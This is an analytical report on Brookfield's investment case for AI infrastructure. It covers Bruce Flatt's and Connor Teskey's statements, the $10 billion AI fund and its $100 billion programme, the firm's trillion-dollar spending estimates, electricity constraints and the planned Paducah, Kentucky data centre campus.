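# Brookfield's investment thesis on AI: what Bruce Flatt and Connor Teskey have said

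## Brookfield, its two leaders and how the firm earns money from AI construction

Brookfield is an investment group, founded in Canada, that manages over $1 trillion for pension funds, insurers, other institutions and a growing number of individuals. It specialises in physical assets with long lives and steady income, such as power plants, pipelines, transport networks and property. Its leaders, Bruce Flatt and Connor Teskey, describe artificial intelligence in similar terms, as a construction programme that will cost trillions of dollars. They say a shortage of electricity holds it back more than anything else. Brookfield raises money to pay for that construction and earns fees on the money it raises.

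Brookfield already had large data centre and energy holdings when it turned to AI. The trade news site Converge Digest lists three data centre companies (Compass Datacenters in North America, Data4 in Europe and DCI in Asia-Pacific), the renewable power developer Neoen and the nuclear technology company Westinghouse. Sikander Rashid, Brookfield's global head of AI infrastructure, put the digital part at about $85 billion in August 2026, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). Executives tend to say "we own" these holdings, but the owners are usually funds that Brookfield manages, which hold clients' money as well as Brookfield's. This affects who loses money if some of the construction turns out to be a mistake.

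### Two companies and two leaders

Brookfield Corporation is the parent company, and Flatt is its chief executive. Besides asset management, it has a real estate business and an insurance business, Brookfield Wealth Solutions, which each had their own session at its September 2025 investor day (Brookfield Corporation, 2025). Brookfield Asset Management, or BAM, is the listed subsidiary that invests clients' money for fees. Its key measure of size is fee-bearing capital, the client money on which it charges management fees. This was $603 billion at the end of 2025 and $672 billion in mid-2026, and Brookfield Corporation reported $682 billion for the third quarter. The headline figure of over $1 trillion also includes assets on which BAM charges no management fee.

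The two sides of the group worked together on a 2026 deal in which Wealth Solutions bought Just Group, an insurer with business in the United Kingdom, and BAM received a $40 billion mandate to invest the money. Teskey told analysts that Wealth Solutions keeps the assets and liabilities on its own balance sheet, while BAM collects a recurring fee and takes on none of the insurance liabilities.

Flatt ran both companies and Teskey was BAM's president until 4 February 2026, when BAM's board made Teskey chief executive. In Brookfield Asset Management's *2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), Flatt called this the next step in a succession process that had started four years earlier. Flatt remained chair of BAM's board and chief executive of the parent. Teskey still heads the renewable energy business, and he now also answers to BAM's shareholders for the growth of its fees. In August 2026, Insider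 Monkey's *Brookfield Asset Management (BAM) & NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* still mistakenly introduced Flatt as BAM's chief executive.

### From the "three Ds" to an AI fund

For several years before Brookfield had an AI fund, its executives organised their case for where to invest around what Teskey calls the "three Ds": digitalization, deglobalization (countries and companies bringing supply chains closer to home) and decarbonization. At BAM's investor day on 10 September 2025, he said that each trend needs more capital than public companies and governments can supply, which leaves a gap for private investors to fill (Brookfield Asset Management, 2025, transcript). He said the firm had told shareholders the same thing in 2024, and that it was "more true today than it was last year".

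AI first came in under digitalization, the first D. In the February 2026 letter, Flatt and Teskey wrote that digitalization was speeding up the need for data, connectivity and AI infrastructure. AI also fits the second theme, since governments that want computing capacity on their own soil have signed agreements with Brookfield. It has changed the third theme too. The same letter replaces decarbonization with "growing power demand", which now includes the energy transition. Brookfield Asset Management's *BAM Q3 2025 transcript* (2025), from the November 2025 call, already listed AI and digital infrastructure, electricity demand and the recovery in real estate as major themes. By August 2026 Teskey was calling AI "probably the largest and fastest-growing theme at Brookfield today". Brookfield's emphasis changed a lot in a year or so, but it hardly changed its argument that private capital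 must fill a gap.

BAM told shareholders in August 2025 that it would start a dedicated AI infrastructure strategy, and by the September investor day it had lined up investors and deals, according to Bloomberg's *Brookfield Says It Lined Up Backers for New AI Strategy* (2025). Teskey said at the investor day that AI needed its own pool of capital. His model was the energy transition business, which BAM had launched in 2021 and which he said now produced over $400 million a year. The AI fund opened on 19 November 2025. The next investor day, on 17 September 2026, had separate sessions for the two companies, according to the agenda in Brookfield Asset Management's *2026 Investor Day Presentation* (2026). At that event, BAM set a target of doubling fee-bearing capital to $1.3 trillion by 2031.

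### How $10 billion is meant to become $100 billion

The Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF) aims to raise $10 billion in equity, which is money that investors put in as owners rather than lenders. According to the launch announcement in insideHPC's *Brookfield Partners with NVIDIA on $100B AI Infrastructure Program* (2025), the fund had $5 billion in commitments on its first day from Brookfield, the chip designer Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority (Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund) and others.

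Nvidia's share is $2 billion, a fifth of the whole target. It became public only in September 2026, through investor documents that the Chinese finance portal 金融界 covered in *英伟达(NVDA.US)再加码AI基建* (2026). Most of the fund's data centres are to follow Nvidia's designs. If the $2 billion was part of the original $5 billion, Brookfield, Kuwait and the remaining investors put up the other $3 billion.

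BAIIF held its first close, when a fund admits its first investors but continues raising money, at the end of the second quarter of 2026. Rashid told analysts about it in August without giving an amount. On the same call, BAM's chief financial officer, Hadley Peer Marshall, said the firm's flagship infrastructure fund had raised $9.3 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as BAIIF is seeking in total.

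The fund is to "anchor" a programme ten times its size. The official release, Brookfield Asset Management's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed*, names two further sources of money, co-investors and "prudent financing", and the mechanism works like this:

1. Investors commit $10 billion to BAIIF, and BAM decides which projects the fund enters.
2. Where a project needs more equity than the fund should risk in one place, BAM offers clients the chance to put money directly into the deal alongside the fund. This is co-investment.
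3. The project borrows the rest. Lenders have a claim on the project's own assets and income, which is why Rashid calls it "asset level financing".

Rashid did not say on the August call how much of the money would come from co-investors and how much from debt. If debt pays for a share *d* of a $100 billion programme, equity must cover 100 × (1 − *d*) billion dollars. The fund supplies $10 billion of that equity, and co-investors must supply the rest. The ratios below are illustrative and do not come from Brookfield.

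| Share paid with debt | Debt | Total equity | From BAIIF | From co-investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60bn | $40bn | $10bn | $30bn |
| 70% | $70bn | $30bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| 80% | $80bn | $20bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 90% | $90bn | $10bn | $10bn | none |

The fund pays for a tenth of the programme whatever the split, and the other nine tenths depend on people who decide deal by deal. Debt also concentrates losses on the owners. If debt finances 70% of the assets, a 15% fall in their value would wipe out half the equity. In August, TD Cowen analyst Cherilyn Radbourne asked Teskey whether credit markets could finance everything the industry had proposed. He answered "Absolutely" and added that Brookfield expected to play a fairly significant role in the lending.

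The $100 billion is best read as a ceiling. According to the release, the fund and its partners will acquire "up to" that amount, and Rashid described a programme "capable of pursuing" roughly that much. He also said on the August call that a single planned campus in Kentucky should attract up to $100 billion of private investment, as much as the entire BAIIF programme. Totals like these measure the value of the projects, and Brookfield's own money may be a small part of it.

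Rashid distinguished BAIIF from two older funds. The flagship infrastructure fund buys data centres, often ones already operating, as one kind of asset among many, and the transition fund develops renewable power for all sorts of customers. BAIIF develops large new "AI factories", Brookfield's and Nvidia's term for data centres built for AI chips, and supplies power specifically to AI sites. More than half of its scope lies outside data centres, in power generated at the customer's site, computing hardware and related businesses.

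### Where the fees come from

Flatt and Teskey wrote in the February letter that essentially all of BAM's distributable earnings, the profit available to pay out to shareholders, come from fees. In the twelve months to June 2026, its fee-related earnings (fees less the cost of earning them) were $3.2 billion, at a margin of 58%. That implies fee revenue of about $5.5 billion, or a little under 1% of the average amount of client money it managed over the year.

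At that rate, a fully subscribed BAIIF would bring in less than $100 million a year. The actual figure is probably higher, because the average includes very large insurance mandates and an equity fund like BAIIF normally charges more. But even at double the rate, BAIIF would add only about 3% to BAM's fee revenue. For AI to matter much to BAM's earnings, it has to bring in money beyond this fund's management fee.

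In August, Alex Blostein of Goldman Sachs asked Teskey how the enormous deal totals would turn into fees. Teskey began by saying that AI deals "are not all going in the AI fund". They also support growth in the real estate, credit, infrastructure and energy strategies, each of which charges its own fees. The credit business matters because debt may fund about three quarters of a large project, and BAM can earn fees on money that clients lend to AI construction as well as on the equity that goes into it.

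Managers commonly charge little or nothing on money that clients co-invest, but Teskey said that access to very large deals persuades the biggest investors to make "very significant fund commitments across our business", and those commitments do pay fees. He also expected large deals to bring in more capital markets and transaction fees, which a manager collects for arranging the financing and the purchase. Later in the call he said that BAM would eventually have several vehicles devoted to AI infrastructure.

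In the same answer, Teskey gave his only figure for how fast AI infrastructure is growing. He said the business generally grows by 15% to 20% a year, and that deployment and activity in AI infrastructure were running at "probably kind of double those run rates", or roughly 30% to 40%. This is a loose estimate of money going into projects, and Teskey gave neither a dollar base for it nor a figure for fees. BAM deployed $21 billion across all its strategies in the second quarter, but the call did not include AI's share.

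AI does not seem to have been the main driver of fundraising yet. BAM raised a record $77 billion in that quarter, of which $45 billion came from Wealth Solutions, the group's own insurance arm. Infrastructure and energy together accounted for $12.5 billion.

Brookfield will need more than insurance money to meet its targets for 2031. According to 金融界, infrastructure is to make up about 16% of the $1.3 trillion, which works out to roughly $210 billion. Brookfield also faces rivals for the same deals, and Rashid acknowledged in August that several competing AI funds had appeared since the firm launched its own. *Brookfield's new CEO flexes the firm's soft power* (Balakrishnan, 2026), an article in the Canadian business outlet The Logic, describes mounting pressure on the firm to set itself apart and meet "lofty financial targets".

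All this gives Brookfield's leaders a direct financial interest in their thesis. They estimate how much capital AI needs (first $7 trillion, later $10 trillion), and they are paid to raise that capital. A larger estimate strengthens the case for a new fund, a bigger flagship and co-investment on a scale that few managers can offer. This interest doesn't make the estimate wrong. Brookfield builds data centres and power plants, so it knows things about their cost that outsiders don't. It would also have been odd for the firm to see a shortage of capital and not raise any. But the estimate is part of a sales pitch as well as a forecast, so it needs checking against sources that don't profit from it.

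Brookfield replies that it takes the same risks as its clients. Teskey told shareholders in September 2025 that the firm invests "significant Brookfield capital" alongside its investors and that this aligns their interests, and Brookfield was among the first to commit money to BAIIF. This helps guard against careless deals, but how much depends on the size of Brookfield's stake, which the launch announcement did not separate from the $5 billion total. It is a weaker safeguard against doing too many deals, because Brookfield collects fees every year whether or not the projects eventually do well. Marshall describes BAM's balance sheet as "asset-light", so most of the capital at risk presumably comes from the parent and its affiliates. If so, a bad AI investment would cost Flatt's company more than Teskey's, although the parent also takes a share of BAM's fees.

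## The estimate of $7 trillion, later $10 trillion

In *Building the Backbone of AI*, a white paper published in August 2025, Brookfield forecast that the world would spend more than $7 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next ten years. It divided the spending into four categories, and BAIIF now invests in the same four, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *$100 Billion Investment Program*. A later Brookfield infographic, *What's behind the AI opportunity when you strip away the hype?*, changed the split but kept the same total.

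| Category | What it covers | White paper | Infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI chips, including their design and manufacture | $4tn | $3.5tn |
| AI factories | New data centres, from buying the land to opening | $2tn | $2tn |
| Power and transmission | Power plants and lines to supply the chips | $0.5tn | $0.5tn |
| Adjacent industries | Fibre, cooling, chip and robot factories | $0.5tn | $1tn |
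| Total | | $7tn+ | $7tn+ |

Half a trillion dollars moved from compute to adjacent industries, perhaps because the two overlap. The white paper lists chip manufacturing under compute and semiconductor manufacturing under adjacent industries. This may count some money twice, since chip makers pay for their factories partly out of chip sales. Brookfield credits these round numbers to internal research, and the split is probably accurate only to within several hundred billion dollars.

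The forecast depends on the future electrical capacity of AI data centres. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the demand of a city like San Francisco. Brookfield estimated that AI data centres had about 7 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, expected about 15 GW by the end of 2025, and forecast 82 GW by 2034, which is growth of about 28% a year over the decade. It also expected the number of installed GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to rise from about 7 million to 45 million.

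These two forecasts are reasonably consistent. They imply about 1 kilowatt of capacity per chip in 2024 and 1.8 kilowatts in 2034, and Brookfield expects newer chips to draw more power. The 82 GW forecast fits less well with the paper's conclusion, where Brookfield says AI demand will exceed 100 GW within ten years and that meeting it will require the $7 trillion. Perhaps the 82 GW refers to data centres in operation and the 100 GW to the capacity customers want.

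### Who has used which figure

According to Brookfield Corporation, Flatt called AI "a $7 trillion opportunity" at the parent company's investor day on 10 September 2025. He also said the firm was working on AI factories worth around $200 billion, and that he thought AI might be its largest business within ten years.

At BAM's own session that day, Brian Kingston, executive chair of the real estate business, said the $7 trillion would pay for data centres, computing capacity and the power to run them, and Rashid repeated the figure. In his prepared remarks, according to Brookfield Asset Management's transcript, Teskey described a "significant market opportunity" in AI but gave no total. Flatt did not give one either in his conversation on stage, where he called the AI build-out "just a giant real estate business".

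Rashid told the September audience that expected investment in the United States alone "might actually be underestimated already". Eleven months later, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026), he gave a new estimate of $10 trillion in capital spending across energy, data centres, compute and adjacent industries. He did not give a period or a breakdown.

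If the $10 trillion also covers ten years, part of the increase may come from a later start date. Starting a year later removes 2025, when Brookfield expected 8 GW of new capacity, and adds 2035, when its growth path implies about 17 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would raise the estimate from $7 trillion to about $7.8 trillion. The rest of the increase probably reflects a higher capacity forecast. In 2025 Brookfield expected worldwide demand to pass 100 GW within ten years, and by August 2026 Rashid was saying that the United States alone would need 100 GW.

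In its summary of the September 2026 investor day, Brookfield Corporation (2026) describes an even larger opportunity of "tens of trillions of dollars". The figure covers electrification and other infrastructure as well as AI, and Brookfield does not attribute it to a speaker, so it shouldn't count as a third version of the AI estimate.

### What a gigawatt costs

Dividing $7 trillion by 75 GW of new capacity gives about $93 billion per gigawatt. Brookfield's own projects seem to cost much less. The Kentucky site would cost up to $100 billion by Rashid's figure and provide more than 2 GW of compute, or at most about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 75 GW would cost at most about $3.75 trillion. The white paper also lists a site in northern France at more than €10 billion for up to 1 GW, though that amount may not include the chips.

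Chip replacement could explain part of the gap, though this is an inference. The $4 trillion for compute covers all GPU sales over the decade, and many chips bought in 2026 will be out of use by 2034. A budget for one new site presumably includes only one set of chips.

There are two rough ways to estimate how much of the $4 trillion goes on replacements:

- Brookfield says computing hardware accounts for up to half the cost of a new AI data centre. Its estimate has $2.5 trillion for buildings and power, so the first set of chips should cost no more than about $2.5 trillion. That leaves at least $1.5 trillion.
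- Suppose each chip lasts five years and the number in use grows smoothly from 7 million to 45 million. Buyers would then need about 63 million chips over the decade, and about 25 million of those would replace old ones. If every chip costs the same, replacements come to about $1.6 trillion.

So replacement might account for about half the difference. Subtracting $1.6 trillion for replacement and $0.5 trillion for adjacent industries, which would not be part of a single site's cost, leaves $4.9 trillion, or about $65 billion per gigawatt. That is still well above the Kentucky figure, but using the 100 GW forecast instead of 82 GW would lower it to about $53 billion, which is close.

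The Kentucky site may also be cheap to build on because it already has transmission lines, water and fibre. Rashid did not say whether the $100 billion includes chips. If it doesn't, it should be compared with the $2.5 trillion for buildings and power, about $33 billion per gigawatt, and Kentucky could turn out to be expensive.

Whatever the exact share, compute is the largest part of the estimate, and chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than power lines. If the replacement figure is about right, more than a fifth of the $7 trillion would go toward replacing equipment at existing sites. Flatt's comparison with real estate fits the buildings better than the equipment inside them.

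### Comparing the total with actual spending

Company accounts provide an outside check on Brookfield's research. The white paper charts capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, using company filings and earnings releases. The five companies spent $164 billion in 2021 and $239 billion in 2024, and Brookfield expected them to spend $325 billion in 2025, which would be growth of about 19% a year from 2021.

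Starting from $325 billion in 2025, their spending would total $7 trillion over 2025–2034 if it grew by about 16% a year. To total $10 trillion over the same ten years, it would have to grow by about 23% a year, reaching about $2.2 trillion in 2034. These companies had already increased their spending slightly faster than the original estimate requires, but they would have to exceed that past growth rate for a whole decade to reach the new one.

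The comparison is inexact because the companies' spending includes items unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out spending by AI developers, governments and Chinese technology firms. The 2025 figure was also an estimate made partway through the year, and a higher starting point would make both totals easier to reach. Still, $7 trillion doesn't seem excessive given what a handful of companies were already spending. It is less clear whether customers will pay enough to sustain that spending for ten years.

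### Why Brookfield expects cheaper AI to need more hardware

AI models keep getting more efficient, so each task needs less computing. Brookfield argues from the Jevons paradox that total demand will rise anyway. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. People had found many more uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Teskey says in the white paper, "More efficiency in AI is going to drive more demand for AI."

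Brookfield's main example is electricity. Over 70 years, it says, the price fell by about 65% after inflation while consumption rose about 15 times. Spending should therefore have grown about 5.25 times (0.35 × 15), which agrees with Brookfield's figure of roughly five. The resulting $3 trillion market is partly hypothetical, though, because Brookfield valued worldwide consumption at American prices.

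A bigger problem is that there were also many more people, with higher incomes and more appliances, who would have used more electricity even if it had never become cheaper.

When a price falls to 0.35 of its old level, total spending rises only if the lower price makes people buy more than 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times as much. If consumption would have grown by a factor of *k* at a constant price, the price cut accounts for the remaining factor of 15/*k*, which is above 2.9 only when *k* is below about 5.25.

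World population has roughly tripled since the early 1950s, which alone accounts for a factor of three. If higher incomes and wider access to electricity also raised use per person by 75%, *k* would reach 5.25, and the lower price would explain none of the growth in spending. That seems quite plausible given how much richer the world has become. AI may still behave as Jevons described, but we can't establish that from the electricity figures.

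According to the white paper, the price OpenAI charged developers per unit of text fell by 99% in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Use would have to rise a hundredfold just to keep developers' total spending level. Brookfield cites rising capital spending at the big technology companies as evidence of demand, but that spending reflects what the companies expect to sell, and customers may buy less.

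In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched leading American ones at a much lower cost. Some investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips and data centres than they had thought. Brookfield replied that developers would use cheaper models more often and for harder jobs. An AI agent, for example, may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. The firm also expected developers to spend some of the savings on research into better models, which uses a lot of computing too.

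Brookfield estimated that DeepSeek's model cost about 75% less to run than a comparable model. At that saving, an agent that makes ten calls to DeepSeek's model for every one a chatbot made to the comparable model would cost two and a half times as much to run. The reply therefore makes sense if agents become widely used. Brookfield expected running models, rather than training them, to account for about three quarters of AI computing demand by 2030, so its forecast depends heavily on everyday use.

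On BAM's August 2026 call, Michael Cyprys of Morgan Stanley described computing capacity as scarce, and Rashid agreed, listing shortages of memory, GPUs and power. Cheaper models had not produced a glut of capacity a year and a half after DeepSeek's release. This is decent evidence for the early part of Brookfield's forecast, but we can infer little from it about demand in 2034.

In the white paper, Brookfield also expected the market for renting GPUs to grow from about $30 billion in 2025 to $251 billion in 2034. The yearly rental figures add up to about $1.4 trillion, roughly a third of the $4 trillion it expected buyers to spend on chips, and rental income also has to cover electricity and buildings. Companies that use their chips themselves instead of renting them out would have to earn back most of the $4 trillion through advertising, software and other products.

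### The promised productivity gains

Brookfield's case for spending so much is that AI will make the world economy far more productive. The white paper projects annual gains of over $10 trillion within a decade. Its conclusion refers to more than $10 trillion of "total economic value", which could be read as a one-off sum, but Rashid clarified in August 2026 that the $10 trillion was annual potential. Flatt makes the same case without a number, telling Barron's in *Investing Opportunities in AI and the Productivity Boom* (2026) that these investments would bring "one of the most productive operating periods in the history of the world".

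World output is about $115 trillion a year, so a gain of $10 trillion would make the economy nearly 9% larger than it would otherwise be. Over ten years, that is about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. This is a lot to expect from one technology, but it is modest compared with the "Age of Abundance" that Brookfield predicts for the longer term, when it expects superhuman intelligence and robots to do much of the work.

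In 2025 Brookfield expected $7 trillion of investment to support productivity gains of $10 trillion a year. In 2026 Rashid expected the same gains to require $10 trillion of investment. If both estimates cover ten years, the expected gain per dollar invested is 30% lower than in the white paper.

Even if AI delivers all the promised gains, the owners of the infrastructure will receive only some of them. Suppose half of the $10 trillion goes to chips that last five years, and investors want a 10% annual return on the whole amount. The owners would need about $1 trillion a year to replace chips and another $1 trillion for investors, before paying for electricity or staff. That $2 trillion is a fifth of the promised annual gains, but it would be half if AI raised output by $4 trillion a year instead.

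## Why Brookfield says power is the binding constraint

A data centre earns nothing until it has electricity, and Brookfield's executives say that securing power is now the slowest part of developing one. In its 2025 white paper, Brookfield estimated that a very large data centre in the United States takes about 12 months to build and 72 months to connect to the grid. Before 2022, construction took just as long, but the connection took 24 months. The chart with these figures has "Max Time" in its title, but Brookfield labels the values as averages. It says the wait approaches ten years in places like California.

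### How the wait works

Before a large site can draw power, the local utility or grid operator has to study whether existing lines, substations and power plants can serve it. Then someone has to pay for and build whatever is missing. Applicants wait for this process in the interconnection queue.

A developer can put up the building while it waits for power. To have both ready together under the old timings, it would apply for power a year before breaking ground. Now it would have to apply five years before, without knowing what equipment the site will hold. Brookfield, citing Nvidia, put the power draw of a rack of AI chips at 30 kilowatts in 2020 and 120 in 2024, and expected 600 for a 2026 model.

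Brookfield's 72-month average may not describe data centres very well. Published figures for American queues usually measure how long new power plants wait to supply the grid. Sites that only draw power apply separately to their utility, and some wait much less. Brookfield credits the average to the energy data firm Enverus but doesn't specify which kind of applicant it covers. A long queue for power plants would still hurt data centres by leaving less electricity available on the grid, but it would be a poor guide to when any particular data centre could open.

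The $0.5 trillion for power and transmission is only about 7% of Brookfield's estimate, so the argument is about delay more than cost. Spread over 75 GW of new capacity, it comes to about $6.7 billion per gigawatt. If a finished site with its chips costs $50 billion per gigawatt and investors want 10% a year, leaving it idle costs $5 billion per gigawatt each year. The developer could then pay double the $6.7 billion for power and still break even by opening 16 months sooner. In practice, developers put off buying chips until they are sure of the power, which reduces the loss but also delays the revenue.

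### What Rashid, Teskey and Flatt have said

Rashid makes the argument most often. In a 2025 interview that Brookfield sponsored, Infrastructure Investor's *AI infrastructure takes centre stage*, he said power had become "the key bottleneck to data centre development", ahead of land and computing capacity. He expected AI sites to move to places with plenty of clean power, such as France, Canada, the Nordic countries and Texas.

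On a call in August 2026, he said the United States needs 100 GW for AI over the next ten years and the grid can make only 30 GW of that available, according to Brookfield Asset Management's transcript. He did not explain how he reached either figure. The remaining 70 GW would be a very large amount for data centres to supply themselves. In August 2025, Brookfield counted about 2.7 GW of off-grid data centre projects announced so far that year.

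In Brookfield Asset Management's *Q3 2025 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2025), Teskey said that data centres and the electrification of industry and transport were contributing to "a structural shortage of generation capacity". In the white paper, though, Brookfield warned that a grid connection could take up to ten years even where there is enough generation.

If there are too few power plants, someone has to build more, but if the shortage is in grid connections, a data centre could open sooner by generating its own electricity or agreeing to use less when the grid is busy. Brookfield invests in power plants and on-site equipment, so it has less to gain from customers using less at busy times.

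According to Insider Monkey, Flatt told a CNBC panel in August 2026 that AI was short of infrastructure, not capital. He was there to discuss Brookfield's role in a $500 billion AI financing plan involving Nvidia. In the Fortune article *AI's future runs through credit desks*, Gul (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the plan, arguing that finance would decide the next AI race. Both could be right if established borrowers can raise money easily and newer ones can't.

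Flatt's view also suits Brookfield commercially, because if money is plentiful, an investment manager needs something else to offer. When Ken Worthington of JPMorgan asked on the August call whether AI investing was getting crowded, Rashid listed energy first among the things that set Brookfield apart.

### Where Brookfield would get the power

Brookfield's largest energy agreement by capacity is with Microsoft. In May 2024 the two companies announced that Brookfield would develop more than 10.5 GW of new renewable power in the United States and Europe between 2026 and 2030. That figure is the plants' maximum output. Wind and solar farms average perhaps 25% to 35% of their maximum, so the plants would average about 2.6 to 3.7 GW. Teskey argues that renewables beat other power sources on price and speed, but new wind and solar farms usually need grid connections too. They add electricity to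 the system but don't get Microsoft's own buildings connected any sooner.

Google's July 2025 agreement covers up to 3 GW of American hydropower, starting with 670 MW from two plants in Pennsylvania. These plants have been running for decades, so they add little new supply. Google is mostly paying for electricity that other customers would otherwise have used, though the money may help keep old dams in service.

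Bloom Energy's fuel cells offer a more direct way around the queue, because a data centre can install them on its own land. They turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. In the white paper, Rashid called such behind-the-meter power "the answer" to the energy bottleneck. Brookfield agreed in October 2025 to finance $5 billion of Bloom's systems and raised the amount to $25 billion less than nine months later.

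The $25 billion is a framework for future projects, so it shows what Brookfield is prepared to finance, not how much equipment is running. At $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, which seems a plausible price, it would buy roughly 6 to 8 GW of fuel cells, or about a tenth of Rashid's 70 GW gap. In 2025 Bloom planned to reach a production capacity of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, and at that rate Brookfield's fuel cells alone would take three or four years to make. Each site also needs a gas supply.

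Nuclear power is further away. In late October 2025, Brookfield announced a partnership with the US government to build $80 billion of reactors using Westinghouse technology. By August 2026, the Department of Energy had committed $17.5 billion in financing for up to ten of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors. Each produces about 1.1 GW, so ten would supply about 11 GW day and night.

The last two AP1000s built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, together cost more than $30 billion and took about a decade. At that price, $80 billion would pay for about five. Builders may get faster and cut costs with practice, but the new reactors are unlikely to supply much power to AI before the mid-2030s.

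### The Kentucky campus

Brookfield's most ambitious plan is for Paducah, Kentucky, where the federal government used to enrich uranium. Rashid said the old plant drew about 3 GW at its peak. After inviting offers in November 2025, the Department of Energy chose Brookfield to lease land and run the data centres, and NextEra Energy, a large American power company, to build and own the power supply.

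Three accounts of the Western Kentucky project differ slightly. The partners set out the plan in July 2026 in Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*. The Department of Energy described it in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and Rashid discussed it a week later on the August call.

| | Companies | Federal government | Rashid |
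|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100bn | more than $100bn | up to $100bn |
| Computing capacity | over 1.2 GW | no separate figure | more than 2 GW |
| Total capacity of the campus | up to 1.8 GW | 1.8 GW | no separate figure |
| New gas generation | up to 2 GW | 2 GW | over 2 GW, including batteries |
| Batteries | up to 2.6 GW | up to 2.6 GW | included above |
| Completion | 2032 | 2031 | no date |

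The companies' figure for computing is probably better because it separates the chips from everything else on the campus. The other 0.6 GW presumably covers cooling, supporting equipment and some reserve. On the companies' figures, $100 billion comes to about $83 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $56 billion per gigawatt of total capacity. Both are closer to Brookfield's worldwide estimate of about $93 billion than the $50 billion that Rashid's figure implied.

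The companies also advertise up to 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources", but more than half of that is batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The gas plant would have only 11% more capacity than the campus. If repairs and maintenance kept it offline a tenth of the time, it would average 1.8 GW, exactly what the campus needs at full load. The region would get surplus power only when the data centres ran below their limit. They often will, but the surplus could be much smaller than 4.6 GW suggests.

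The campus will still depend on the grid. NextEra's gas plant will connect to it, and two local cooperatives, Big Rivers Electric and Jackson Purchase Energy, will provide the electric service. Paducah's main advantage is that it already has the transmission lines that other developers wait years for. This supports Brookfield's view that grid connections are scarce, but there can't be many disused sites that once drew 3 GW.

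Much of the plan was still a proposal in July. The government had selected the companies, but they had yet to negotiate and sign the definitive contracts. Kentucky's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, also had to approve the power agreement. The companies did not name a tenant for the data centres. *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy ‘hub’ projects* (Penrod, 2026) reports that by October NextEra had definitive agreements for three federally backed energy hubs, including one in Texas and one in Pennsylvania. Kentucky may be the third, which would mean the project now has a definitive agreement.

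If all goes well, the campus will start operating in 2028 and reach full size in 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026). Flatt called it "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", but NextEra will pay for the power plant, and the customers may well buy the chips.

### Is power really the scarcest thing?

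Rashid was inconsistent about this on the August call. He called energy the largest bottleneck, said a few minutes later that "the bottleneck is chips and power", and later added memory. All three can be scarce at once, but the one that arrives last determines when a given site opens.

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave some independent support for putting power first. He said the company could end up with chips in stock that it had nowhere to plug in. Microsoft buys both chips and electricity, so his statement is better evidence than one from someone who sells power. But it concerns one company and is a year old.

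Rashid's figure of 30 GW from the grid is easier to dispute. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25% at the busiest times, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. On paper, that capacity would more than cover the 70 GW gap.

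The Duke estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower. Some AI customers also won't accept interruptions. But batteries or backup generators could supply those customers during the busiest hours, and the batteries planned for Kentucky might do this. If even half of the 76 GW is usable, new connection rules could let the grid serve as much extra demand as dozens of new power plants would. That would benefit data centre owners, including Brookfield, but it would reduce their need for the on-site power that Brookfield also wants to finance.

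Large gas plants also take years to build. Kentucky Power wants to build one in eastern Kentucky for a data centre campus planned by TeraWulf, and the plant would start operating by 2031 (Tate, 2026, *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*). NextEra expects to finish its hubs in Texas and Pennsylvania in 2032, even though it is already spending an initial $3.3 billion on turbines and other equipment with long delivery times, Penrod reports. A large gas plant planned in 2026 therefore takes five or six years, about as long as the queue Brookfield complains of. Fuel cells and other small units are faster, which helps explain why Brookfield increased its commitment to Bloom so quickly.

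Having enough power also doesn't help where residents don't want the data centre. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data centre measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A gas plant next to the data centre might ease the worry about bills, but it would increase the worry about air pollution. Building on federal land, as at Paducah, may give local voters less say.

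### Who pays for the electricity

Brookfield and NextEra say the Kentucky project will pay for its own power supply and protect other customers. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, promised "not a dollar of added cost" on existing customers' bills. Elsewhere in Brookfield's release, the partners make a narrower promise to protect current households and small businesses, which leaves out large industrial users. The promises matter because the campus alone could draw 60% more power than Big Rivers' total capacity of 1,114 megawatts, which includes power it buys under contract.

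Having NextEra own the plant does remove one important risk. A regulated utility normally recovers the cost of a new plant from its customers, and if a data centre closes early or never reaches full size, the others may have to cover the rest. Kentucky Power's project shows why people worry. The gas plant would cost $2.81 billion, and The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant* (2026) describes concern about household bills in one of the state's poorest regions. Kentucky Power will also buy capacity for two years from a pair of 71-year-old coal plants as a backstop, apparently for the same campus, according to Tate (2026), in *A Kentucky data center’s backstop to meet energy needs?*

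At Paducah, the protection will depend on the contract that goes to the Public Service Commission. That contract needs to make the data centre pay for grid upgrades and for backup power when the gas plant is down, and keep paying if it uses less electricity than planned.

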